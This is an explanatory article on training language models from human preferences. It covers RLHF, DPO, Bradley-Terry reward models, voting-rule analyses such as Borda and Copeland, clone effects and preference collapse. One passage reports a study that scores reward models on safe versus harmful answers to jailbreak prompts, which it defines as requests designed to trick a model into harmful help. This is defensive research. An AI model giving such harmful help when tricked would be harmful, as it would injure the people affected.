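# Training language models on human preferences: personalisation, social norms and connected devices

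## How is a language model trained on human preferences?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. The model can then continue almost any text, but this training does not favour careful explanations over popular misconceptions, because the writing contains both. In preference training, which comes afterwards, people choose between two answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model to produce answers like the chosen one more often.

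Most training on human preferences uses one of two methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between answers to train a second model that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on these choices, without a separate scoring model. Researchers who want a model to suit one user, follow a community's norms or run the devices in a shared home often start from one of these methods and so adopt its assumptions.

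### What one choice records

Suppose somebody asks a model to write a message to a neighbour who practises the drums at eleven at night. Answer A is two curt lines threatening to call the landlord. Answer B is four polite lines proposing quiet hours after nine. A woman whose job is to compare answers picks B.

She may prefer B because she likes its softer tone. That is a matter of taste, and a colleague who prefers bluntness would be equally right. She may think B is better because, unlike A, it tells the neighbour what to do. That is a judgement of quality, which she could defend with reasons. Or she may believe that people shouldn't open a message to a neighbour with a threat. That is a social norm, a shared standard of conduct that applies to her even when she wants to send A.

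Each record in the training data contains a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected answer y_l, which together make up a preference pair. The record doesn't show whether the choice reflects a taste or a norm. The difference matters because a taste is a reason to adapt the model to one person, while a norm is sometimes a reason to refuse to.

Professional labelling makes the record of people's preferences even less clear. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected choices for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. The contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written. OpenAI asked them to infer what the writer had wanted and to consider whether the answer was truthful or could cause harm. Each choice in the dataset therefore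 combines the labeller's own view, her guess about what a stranger wanted and OpenAI's guidelines.

### From choices to a score

The approach grew out of work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train a system on tasks where nobody could write a formula for success. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People needed three to five seconds per pair. Between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough for most of the standard tasks, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method needed so little human time because the team fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and the robot then trained on that model's scores instead of a person's judgments.

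InstructGPT applied the same idea to text. Its training began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is already a usable assistant. A policy, π(y|x), is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. Below, the fine-tuned model is the reference policy, π_ref.

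OpenAI next collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is an efficient way to collect pairs because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI trained the reward model, r(x,y), on these pairs. It is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with the last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number.

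Nobody ever gave the contractors' answers a number, though, so the method needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y_w chosen over y_l) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, people choose each one half the time. They choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and 88% of the time if it leads by two. Christiano and colleagues point out that the Elo rating system in chess also predicts the result of a game from a difference in points.

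Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

A reward model's loss on a pair of answers is 0.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

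Ouyang and colleagues tested how well the fitted score predicts people's choices by dividing the labellers into groups. Their reward models picked the chosen answer 72.4% of the time for labellers whose data was used in training, and 69.6% of the time for labellers whose data was not. These rates are reasonable, given that the labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

### From a score to behaviour

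The last stage of RLHF trains the policy itself, to maximise

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by β. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's own answers, and it equals zero when the two policies are the same. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference policy. Without the penalty, the policy would move towards strange text that the reward model overrates, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was fitted on. The penalty also discourages the policy from giving one high-scoring answer every time.

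OpenAI did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. The algorithm then makes the answer a little more probable if the result is higher than expected and a little less probable if it is lower. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. It is the awkward part of RLHF because it requires running the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and usually a fourth network that estimates the expected score. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the fourth network and instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

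The objective has an exact solution, whatever algorithm one uses to approach it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

Suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often, with rewards 1 and 0, and β = 0.5. The first answer gets weight 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 and the second gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Divided by their sum, the weights become about 88% and 12%. The optimal policy still gives the worse answer about one time in eight because always giving the better one would score lower overall. Always giving the better answer has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.35, for a net 0.65, while the 88/12 mixture has an average reward of 0.88 and a penalty of 0.16, for a net 0.72. With β =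 5 the better answer's share would rise only to 55%, and with β = 0.1 it would rise to nearly 100%.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the untuned GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Labellers who had contributed no training data had similar preferences. The prompts came from real customers, but paid labellers judged the answers rather than the customers themselves.

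### DPO: the same aim without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can read the exact solution backwards. It gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the reward for which a known policy is the best:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) looks fatal, because computing it would mean summing over every text the model could possibly write. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and cancels. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

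loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses probabilities that the language model can compute directly, so the developer needs no separate reward model. The model generates no text during training. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, much as in supervised learning. The model also acts as its own reward model, in which an answer's score is β times the amount by which training has raised the answer's log-probability.

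At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so for any pair of answers both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance that a person chooses y_w is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If, later in training with β = 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen answer y_w has risen by 2 relative to the reference (about seven times as probable) and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3 (about a twentieth as probable), the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The predicted chance is then σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47.

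The next step again raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. A pair that the model still ordered wrongly, with a margin of −0.5, would get a weight of 0.62, so training concentrates on the pairs the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

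The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the chosen answer had gone down by 1 and the rejected one down by 6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss still 0.47. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, cites several studies in which DPO lowered the probability of both answers while widening the gap. The lost probability goes to answers that no person compared.

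The first results were nonetheless good. On summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they picked DPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues did almost no tuning of DPO. DPO did as well as RLHF with much less work, which helps explain why it spread.

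### Where the two methods part

In theory, RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy, but the proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the preference pairs are plentiful and cover the answers that matter, and that the networks are flexible enough to represent the right solution. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the last assumption fails. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy cannot represent the ideal behaviour, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. If the reward model is the weak part, DPO has the advantage because it does not train a separate reward model. They proved these results mathematically, and small experiments with a 774-million-parameter model supported them.

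The same work gives a reason to expect DPO to need more data. A policy has to build into each word the value of everything that might come after it, which is more complicated to learn than a reward model's task of judging a finished answer. In an artificial two-word task where only k of d features affect the reward, the best reward estimator's error shrinks like k·log(d)/n with n samples, while DPO's error shrinks like d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the numerators are roughly 69 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

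The reference policy can also cause problems. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods have different optima if the reference policy favours the rejected answer too strongly. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a small example of where the missing probability can go. There are three possible answers, and the reference policy gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third zero. In the only training pair, the first answer was preferred to the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has probability zero, however the rest is divided, so a policy that gives the untested third answer 90% minimises the loss. Under RLHF, the third answer's probability stays at zero because the solution multiplies the reference probability.

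Xu and colleagues then ran the best-known early test of the two methods on real tasks. On a public collection of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's output in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. On competitive programming problems, the PPO model solved 22.4% of the test problems and the model before preference training solved 15.2%. The DPO model solved none and had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. However, PPO needed careful handling to do this well. On another set of programming problems, a basic PPO run lowered the success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three technical changes, most importantly larger batches, raised it to 44.4%. This sensitivity probably helps explain why the 2023 and 2024 comparisons reached opposite results.

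Later work suggests that much of the difference between these methods comes from the age of the answers they learn from. Ordinary DPO is "offline", meaning that all its answers were written before training began, whereas PPO and GRPO are "online" and learn from answers that the current policy has just written. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied only the age of the answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on pairs that were never refreshed, refreshed every few steps, or refreshed at every step, and trained it with GRPO for comparison.

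| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Win rate on user requests (AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, answers never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

DPO performs about as well as GRPO when it trains on fresh answers, but a person or a program then has to label those answers during training. For user requests, Lanchantin and colleagues labelled them with a reward model, the component that DPO was designed to remove.

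The newest evidence is consistent with this. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports experiments on the same 170,000 comparisons that Xu and colleagues used. As offline DPO moved the policy further from the reference, the model's accuracy at predicting held-out human choices kept rising, but the win rate of its own answers peaked and then fell. A GRPO run showed no such decline, though DPO had the higher win rate at small distances from the reference. An overview from the same year, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), also says that DPO uses less memory but that the two methods are not equivalent in practice. Offline DPO is a sensible tool for a light adjustment from a fixed file of choices, but it is risky for a large change in behaviour.

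Finer distinctions between methods deserve some scepticism. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs under identical conditions, mostly on school mathematics. None of the 19 variants of the DPO loss was significantly better than the original. One variant, SimPO, ranked last among the main preference methods for models with 1.5 billion parameters but first for models with 7 billion. An online method led at the smaller size, with 58.0% against DPO's 49.1%, but Li did not run it at the larger size. The preference pairs contrasted correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, so it is unclear how far these results apply to human preferences.

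### Adapters

Both methods, as described so far, may change every weight in the network. This takes a lot of computing resources, and the developer has to store a complete new model each time. An adapter avoids both problems. The most common kind, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that means 131,000 trainable numbers at rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so it can also serve as the reference policy. Adapters are small enough to make it feasible to keep a separate one for each user, group or device.

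At 3 billion parameters, Li found hardly any difference in results between training so few numbers with LoRA and training the full model. Models trained by imitation scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with LoRA. DPO models scored 14.4% with full training and 16.0% with LoRA, a gap within the variation between repeated runs. The scores are low because the models often put a right answer in the wrong format. Li's comparison covers one model size and one mathematics test, so it is some evidence that adapters work about as well as full training, but it doesn't show that they can hold a person's preferences.

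### One score for everybody

The reward model r(x,y) takes a prompt and an answer as inputs, but not the person judging the answer. RLHF therefore assumes that a single scale of better and worse underlies everybody's choices, as does DPO, which starts from the same formula. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this assumption, the method treats the people who label the data as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

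In the example of the drummer's neighbour, suppose that ten people compare the two messages, and seven always choose the polite one while three always choose the blunt one. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the polite message scores 0.85 points higher. The data would look the same, on average, if all ten people shared the same preference but wavered, each picking the polite message 70% of the time, so the fitted score cannot distinguish a divided group from a hesitant one. Policy training then exaggerates the majority's preference. If the reference policy writes the two messages equally often, the trained policy writes the polite one 84% of the time at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it does so more than 99.9% of the time, and the blunt message almost disappears even though it was chosen in 30% of the comparisons.

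Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI recognised this difficulty from the start. Their labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, most comparisons went to a single labeller, so the team could not tell from the data which prompts people disagreed on. They wrote that no system could suit everyone's preferences, and suggested models that different groups could adjust. One option is to give the reward model a third input, for the user. Another is to keep a single score and study how it compromises between people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, such a score ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a very old voting rule.

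### Human choices among other kinds of feedback

InstructGPT's last two training stages relied mainly on human comparisons, and in 2024 Xu and colleagues listed ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as products of RLHF with PPO. Developers now also use two other sources of feedback. In AI feedback, a language model compares answers using a rubric or written constitution that people supply. In automatically checked tasks, a program determines whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests, so the feedback doesn't depend on opinion.

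Lanchantin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, trained one model on both mathematics and ordinary user requests. For mathematics, they used a checking program and made each DPO pair from one correct and one incorrect solution. No checker exists for ordinary requests, so they used a public reward model that predicts people's preferences and paired its highest-scoring answer with its lowest-scoring one. The model trained on both kinds of task did better on average than models trained on one kind alone, and training on mathematics even improved its answers to ordinary requests. The model was of modest size, and the training mixture in a commercial model of 2026 may be quite different. A checking program cannot simply replace people, because the score for something like a message to a noisy neighbour still comes, through one or more models, from somebody's choice between two answers.

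## What does the model learn when the people rating it disagree?

A reward model gives each answer one score, so it puts the answers in a single order even if the people who compared them disagree about the order. Any procedure that turns people's conflicting preferences into one order is a voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, argue that many machine-learning systems apply such rules without anyone having examined them as voting rules. The Bradley-Terry loss applies an old voting rule whose strengths and faults are well known.

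### The Borda count

Suppose raters compare three messages to the neighbour who drums at night. Message A proposes fixed quiet hours, B invites him to talk the problem over, and C is a wordier version of B. Of the raters, 60% want a firm proposal and rank the messages A, B, C. The other 40% find the proposal bossy and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how many raters prefer each message to each of the others.

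| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Message B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Message C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both of its rivals 60% to 40%, so it would win an election based on head-to-head majorities. But the reward model gives B the highest score. In the best fit, B scores 0.31 points more than A, and A scores 1.24 points more than C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% do.

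Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores fitted in RLHF rank answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation back to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

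The proof is short. Let p(y,z) be the share of people who choose answer y over answer z. The loss, added up over all ordered pairs, is

L = −Σ p(y,z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) )

At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For the score of answer y, this means

Σ_z [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − p(y,z) ] = 0

The model's predicted average win rate for y must therefore equal y's average win rate in the data. If we count each answer as tying with itself, every answer is compared with the same list of answers. The predicted average for an answer with score t is then the average of σ( t − r(z) ) over all answers z in that list, which always rises with t. So an answer has a higher score exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

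The model can match every option's average win rate while getting individual pairs wrong. In the example, it predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time, which average 70%. The true figures are 40% and 100%, which also average 70%.

The result carries over to the policy. Halpern and colleagues point out that the answers with the highest Borda counts rise most in probability relative to the reference policy. This also holds for DPO under the same ideal conditions.

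B is a defensible winner because it is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of the raters. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and the classic complaint against it is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to only 50%, so A would win.

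### Near-duplicate answers

The influence of message C is harder to defend. Nobody ranks C first, and it is only a rewording of B, but B came first because it easily beat C. If the developer removes C from the comparisons, A beats B by 60% to 40%.

Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones. Clones matter here because language models write many versions of the same answer, and which versions the raters see depends partly on random sampling.

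In the example, every rater notices that C is slightly worse than B, but clones can change the order even when raters can't tell them apart. Suppose that 60% of people choose P over Q, 65% choose Q over R, and people split evenly between P and R. P has an average win rate of 55%, just ahead of Q's 52.5%. Now add a rewording of R that people can't tell from the original. P's average drops to 53.3% and Q's rises to 56.7%, so Q takes the lead although nobody's preferences have changed.

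Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard way of fitting a reward model has this weakness and proposed a weighted loss to repair it:

loss = −Σ w(y) · w(z) · p(y,z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) ) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

The second term is a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. The weight w(y) measures how unusual an answer is. Each answer is a point in space, given by its embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers). An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. If P, Q and R each start with a third of the weight, adding a rewording of R splits R's third between the two versions. The weighted averages don't change, so P keeps its lead.

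Procaccia and colleagues tried this on the request "Describe Paris". A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater who valued food, art and romance differently. With the ordinary loss, descriptions that focused on romance got the highest average reward, but after the team added near-duplicates to the data, those that focused on art did. With the weighted loss, adding near-duplicates barely changed the rewards. The demonstration used one prompt and simulated raters, and the team drew no conclusion about how often near-duplicates distort real datasets.

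The repair depends on a choice of embedding, distance measure and boundary for the space of possible answers. It also requires people's preferences to change gradually across that space. The drummer example breaks this condition, because every rater chooses B over C, however similar the two are. If A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each, B's lead over A shrinks from 0.31 points to about 0.11, but B still wins. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but in practice a language model often writes new answers for each comparison, so each answer appears only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one candidate.

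### How training enlarges a majority

Policy training can exaggerate a majority's lead, as it did with the 70/30 split over the polite and blunt messages. The size of the effect depends on β. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, the answers' fitted scores differ by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the reference policy produces both answers equally often, the optimal policy produces the more popular one e^(0.405/β) times as often as the other.

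| KL penalty weight β | Majority's answer | Minority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 0% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy never gives the minority's answer. With no penalty at all, this happens even when raters split 51% to 49%.

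In this example, setting β to 1 reproduces people's preferences exactly, but only because the reference policy produced the two answers equally often. If it had produced the majority's answer 20% of the time, the trained policy at β = 1 would produce it only 27% of the time, even though 60% of people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that a perfect reward model would not prevent this, because the bias comes from the KL penalty.

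Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety in the policy's answers. The optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r, regardless of the reference policy. For the two answers above, that is 60% and 40%. In practice, they had to restrict the method to text that resembles natural language. Compared with standard RLHF, it lowered the divergence between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model.

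These tests compared the policy with a reward model rather than a new poll of people, so any error in the reward model remains. In the drummer example, a policy that matched the fitted scores would write B 51% of the time and A 38%, although 60% of the raters like A best. If the answers started out equally likely, standard RLHF at β = 0.1 would write B more than 95% of the time. It is also doubtful whether a policy should always match people's preferences. Varied answers make sense when tastes differ, but if 40% of raters mistakenly choose a false answer, nobody benefits from a model that repeats it 40% of the time.

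### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between people with different tastes as one case of a wider problem, which they call hidden context. Hidden context is anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions she was following or a passing error of judgement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, the model still learns to rank answers by their average value to people. The ranking can be wrong when hidden context matters much more for some answers than for others. They give the example of an assistant that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students.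 The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may determine whether a poorer student can afford college. Comparisons record which answer someone chose but not how much it mattered to them, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. No method can always recover the average value of answers from such comparisons alone. The next section examines how much users can lose because of this.

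Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which standard applied to which pair. The team then gave their reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a model into giving harmful help.

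| Type of score | Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | More helpful answer scored higher (ordinary prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
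| Categorical distribution, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness labels almost always scored the safe answer higher, but it did no better than chance at recognising helpfulness. Training on a mix of harmlessness and helpfulness labels produced a compromise, a model that scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of the pairs. Harmful answers often look helpful, and part of the training data rewarded answers for looking helpful.

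The last four rows show the team's remedy, distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the reward model produces a range of possible scores for each answer. In the version with normal distributions, each answer has a mean m and a spread s, and the predicted chance that a person chooses answer a over answer b is

Φ( (m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the predicted chance is 92%. If both spreads are 2, it is only 64%. The model can therefore account for inconsistent choices by widening the spread. The categorical version instead assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so the distribution can have more than one peak.

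The spreads help to detect hidden context. In the version that uses normal distributions, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness labels. The figure was just 53% when the model was trained on a mix of the two without being told that the data combined two standards.

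For the cautious scores, the team judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so an answer that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other gets a low score. All of the improvement came from this caution, since the average of the distribution did worse on jailbreaks than an ordinary single score. The experiment tested only how reward models scored fixed pairs of answers, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave. Caution also penalises any answer that divides people, such as information about the Pell Grant. The method can show a developer where raters conflict, but to serve the poorer student the model would need to know something about her, as the user-specific models discussed later are designed to do.

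Some of the disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same rater gave to answers to similar prompts, and counted scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. In PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the typical rater was inconsistent on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, another public dataset, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be deliberate, since the prompts were not identical. Still, a 60/40 split in the labels is weak evidence that the public is divided into two groups of that size.

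### When everyone agrees but the reward model does not

If every rater prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks it higher, so a reward model with unrestricted scores does too. In practice, however, a reward model's scores cannot be set independently, because the same parameters compute all of them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can rank an answer below another even though every rater prefers it. The result applies to the Bradley-Terry loss and many similar ones.

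A construction in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows why. In this version, with numbers added, the reward model uses two features of each message, detail and politeness. Message X scores (1, 0), Y scores (0, 0) and Z scores (−0.01, 0.01). A rater who cares twice as much about politeness as about detail values X at 0.5, Z at 0.005 and Y at 0, so she slightly prefers Z to Y.

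Suppose we limit the size of the model's weights by requiring their squares to add up to 1. X appears in two of the three comparisons and has far more detail in both, so the loss is lowest when nearly all the weight goes to detail. The best weights are about 1 for detail and 0.004 for politeness. Z then scores −0.01, below Y. This mistake adds very little to the loss because the two scores are so close. The loss on the pair is 0.698, compared with 0.693 if the scores were equal.

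With a single rater and no limit on the weights, the weights could grow until the model got all three comparisons right. When raters disagree, the disagreement itself limits the weights, because a large score gap between two disputed answers greatly increases the training loss for everyone who chose the other way. In the example constructed by Ge and colleagues, two groups of raters agree on only one pair among six answers, a pair of near-copies, and the fitted model gets that pair wrong.

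A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a solution. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or if it comes from a neural network with one hidden layer and a limit on its parameters. For polynomials of degree d, their counterexample uses d(d+1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The answers also have to be arranged in a very particular way, so the theorem shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common.

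Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a linear model respects unanimous preferences if the differences between the answers compared in its training data are all the same size and point evenly in every direction of the feature space. Developers can equalise the sizes by rescaling, which would give the comparison of Y and Z as much influence as the others. Covering every direction may require new comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents an algorithm that violated unanimous and majority preferences less often than Bradley-Terry training on both artificial and real data.

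These results matter less in practice for large groups of raters, who seldom agree completely. They matter more when a few written principles take the place of raters. If a developer compares answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a reward model could in theory give the higher score to an answer that is worse on all three.

A more flexible model can even fit the ratings worse. Three groups of raters can produce a cycle, in which two thirds of people choose the first answer over the second, two thirds choose the second over the third, and two thirds choose the third over the first. Matching each majority requires a score gap of 0.69, so the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The cycle doesn't arise in a crude model that cannot distinguish some of the answers. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability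 Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, proved that a richer representation of the answers reduces one part of the error but tends to increase the part due to cycles. In their experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

### Majority labels and single labels

A developer can also settle each disagreement before training, by asking several people about each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and treat the minority's labels as noise. The reward model then follows a different voting rule, known as Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. In the drummer example, A now always beats B and C, and B always beats C, so their average win rates become 100%, 50% and 0%, and A wins.

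A majority label is the same whether 51% or 99% of raters preferred the response. When all the labels for a pair agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens, so only a penalty on large scores or stopping training early keeps the gap small. Majority labels can therefore make preference collapse worse. Ge and colleagues also proved that a linear reward model trained on majority labels can still violate unanimous preferences.

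These failures raise the question of why RLHF works so well. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) answer in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that it respects majorities under conditions they consider mild. According to Dong and colleagues' summary, the condition is that a single person labels each pair. The Borda theorem shows why this helps. With one label per pair, every recorded win rate is 0% or 100%, so the Borda count gives the same order as Copeland's rule, and an answer that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the top score.

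Part of this condition matches practice, since most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were judged by one labeller each. But the majority label is then just that one person's choice. Suppose a different, randomly chosen rater judges each of the three pairs in the drummer example. A wins both of its comparisons with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. B comes first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle and all three messages tie. Training can therefore follow the recorded labels whenever they give a clear order and still usually fail to put the message that most people prefer first.

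Real datasets also depart from the condition because they contain many similar requests, each with its own pair of answers and its own rater. A reward model is useful only because it generalises across such requests. If a hundred people ask for help with a noisy neighbour, and a different rater compares a firm proposal with a friendly invitation each time, about 60 raters will prefer the proposal and 40 the invitation. A reward model that treats these requests alike is again trained on a 60/40 split, even though each pair has only one label.

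## How much do users lose by averaging, and can another rule do better?

The college adviser in the previous section learned to leave out the Pell Grant because comparisons do not record how much an answer matters to a student. Suppose the value of an answer to a student ranges from 0 to 1. For 20% of students, the answer that mentions the grant is worth 1 and the answer that omits it is worth 0. For the other 80%, the answer that mentions the grant is worth 0 and the shorter answer that omits it is worth 0.109.

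Each student's choices follow her own Bradley-Terry model. If one answer is better for her by d, she chooses it with probability σ(ηd), where the choice sharpness η measures how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. At η = 4.6, the students who need the grant choose the answer that mentions it 99% of the time. The others hardly care, so they choose the shorter answer only 62% of the time. Across all students, each answer wins half of the comparisons.

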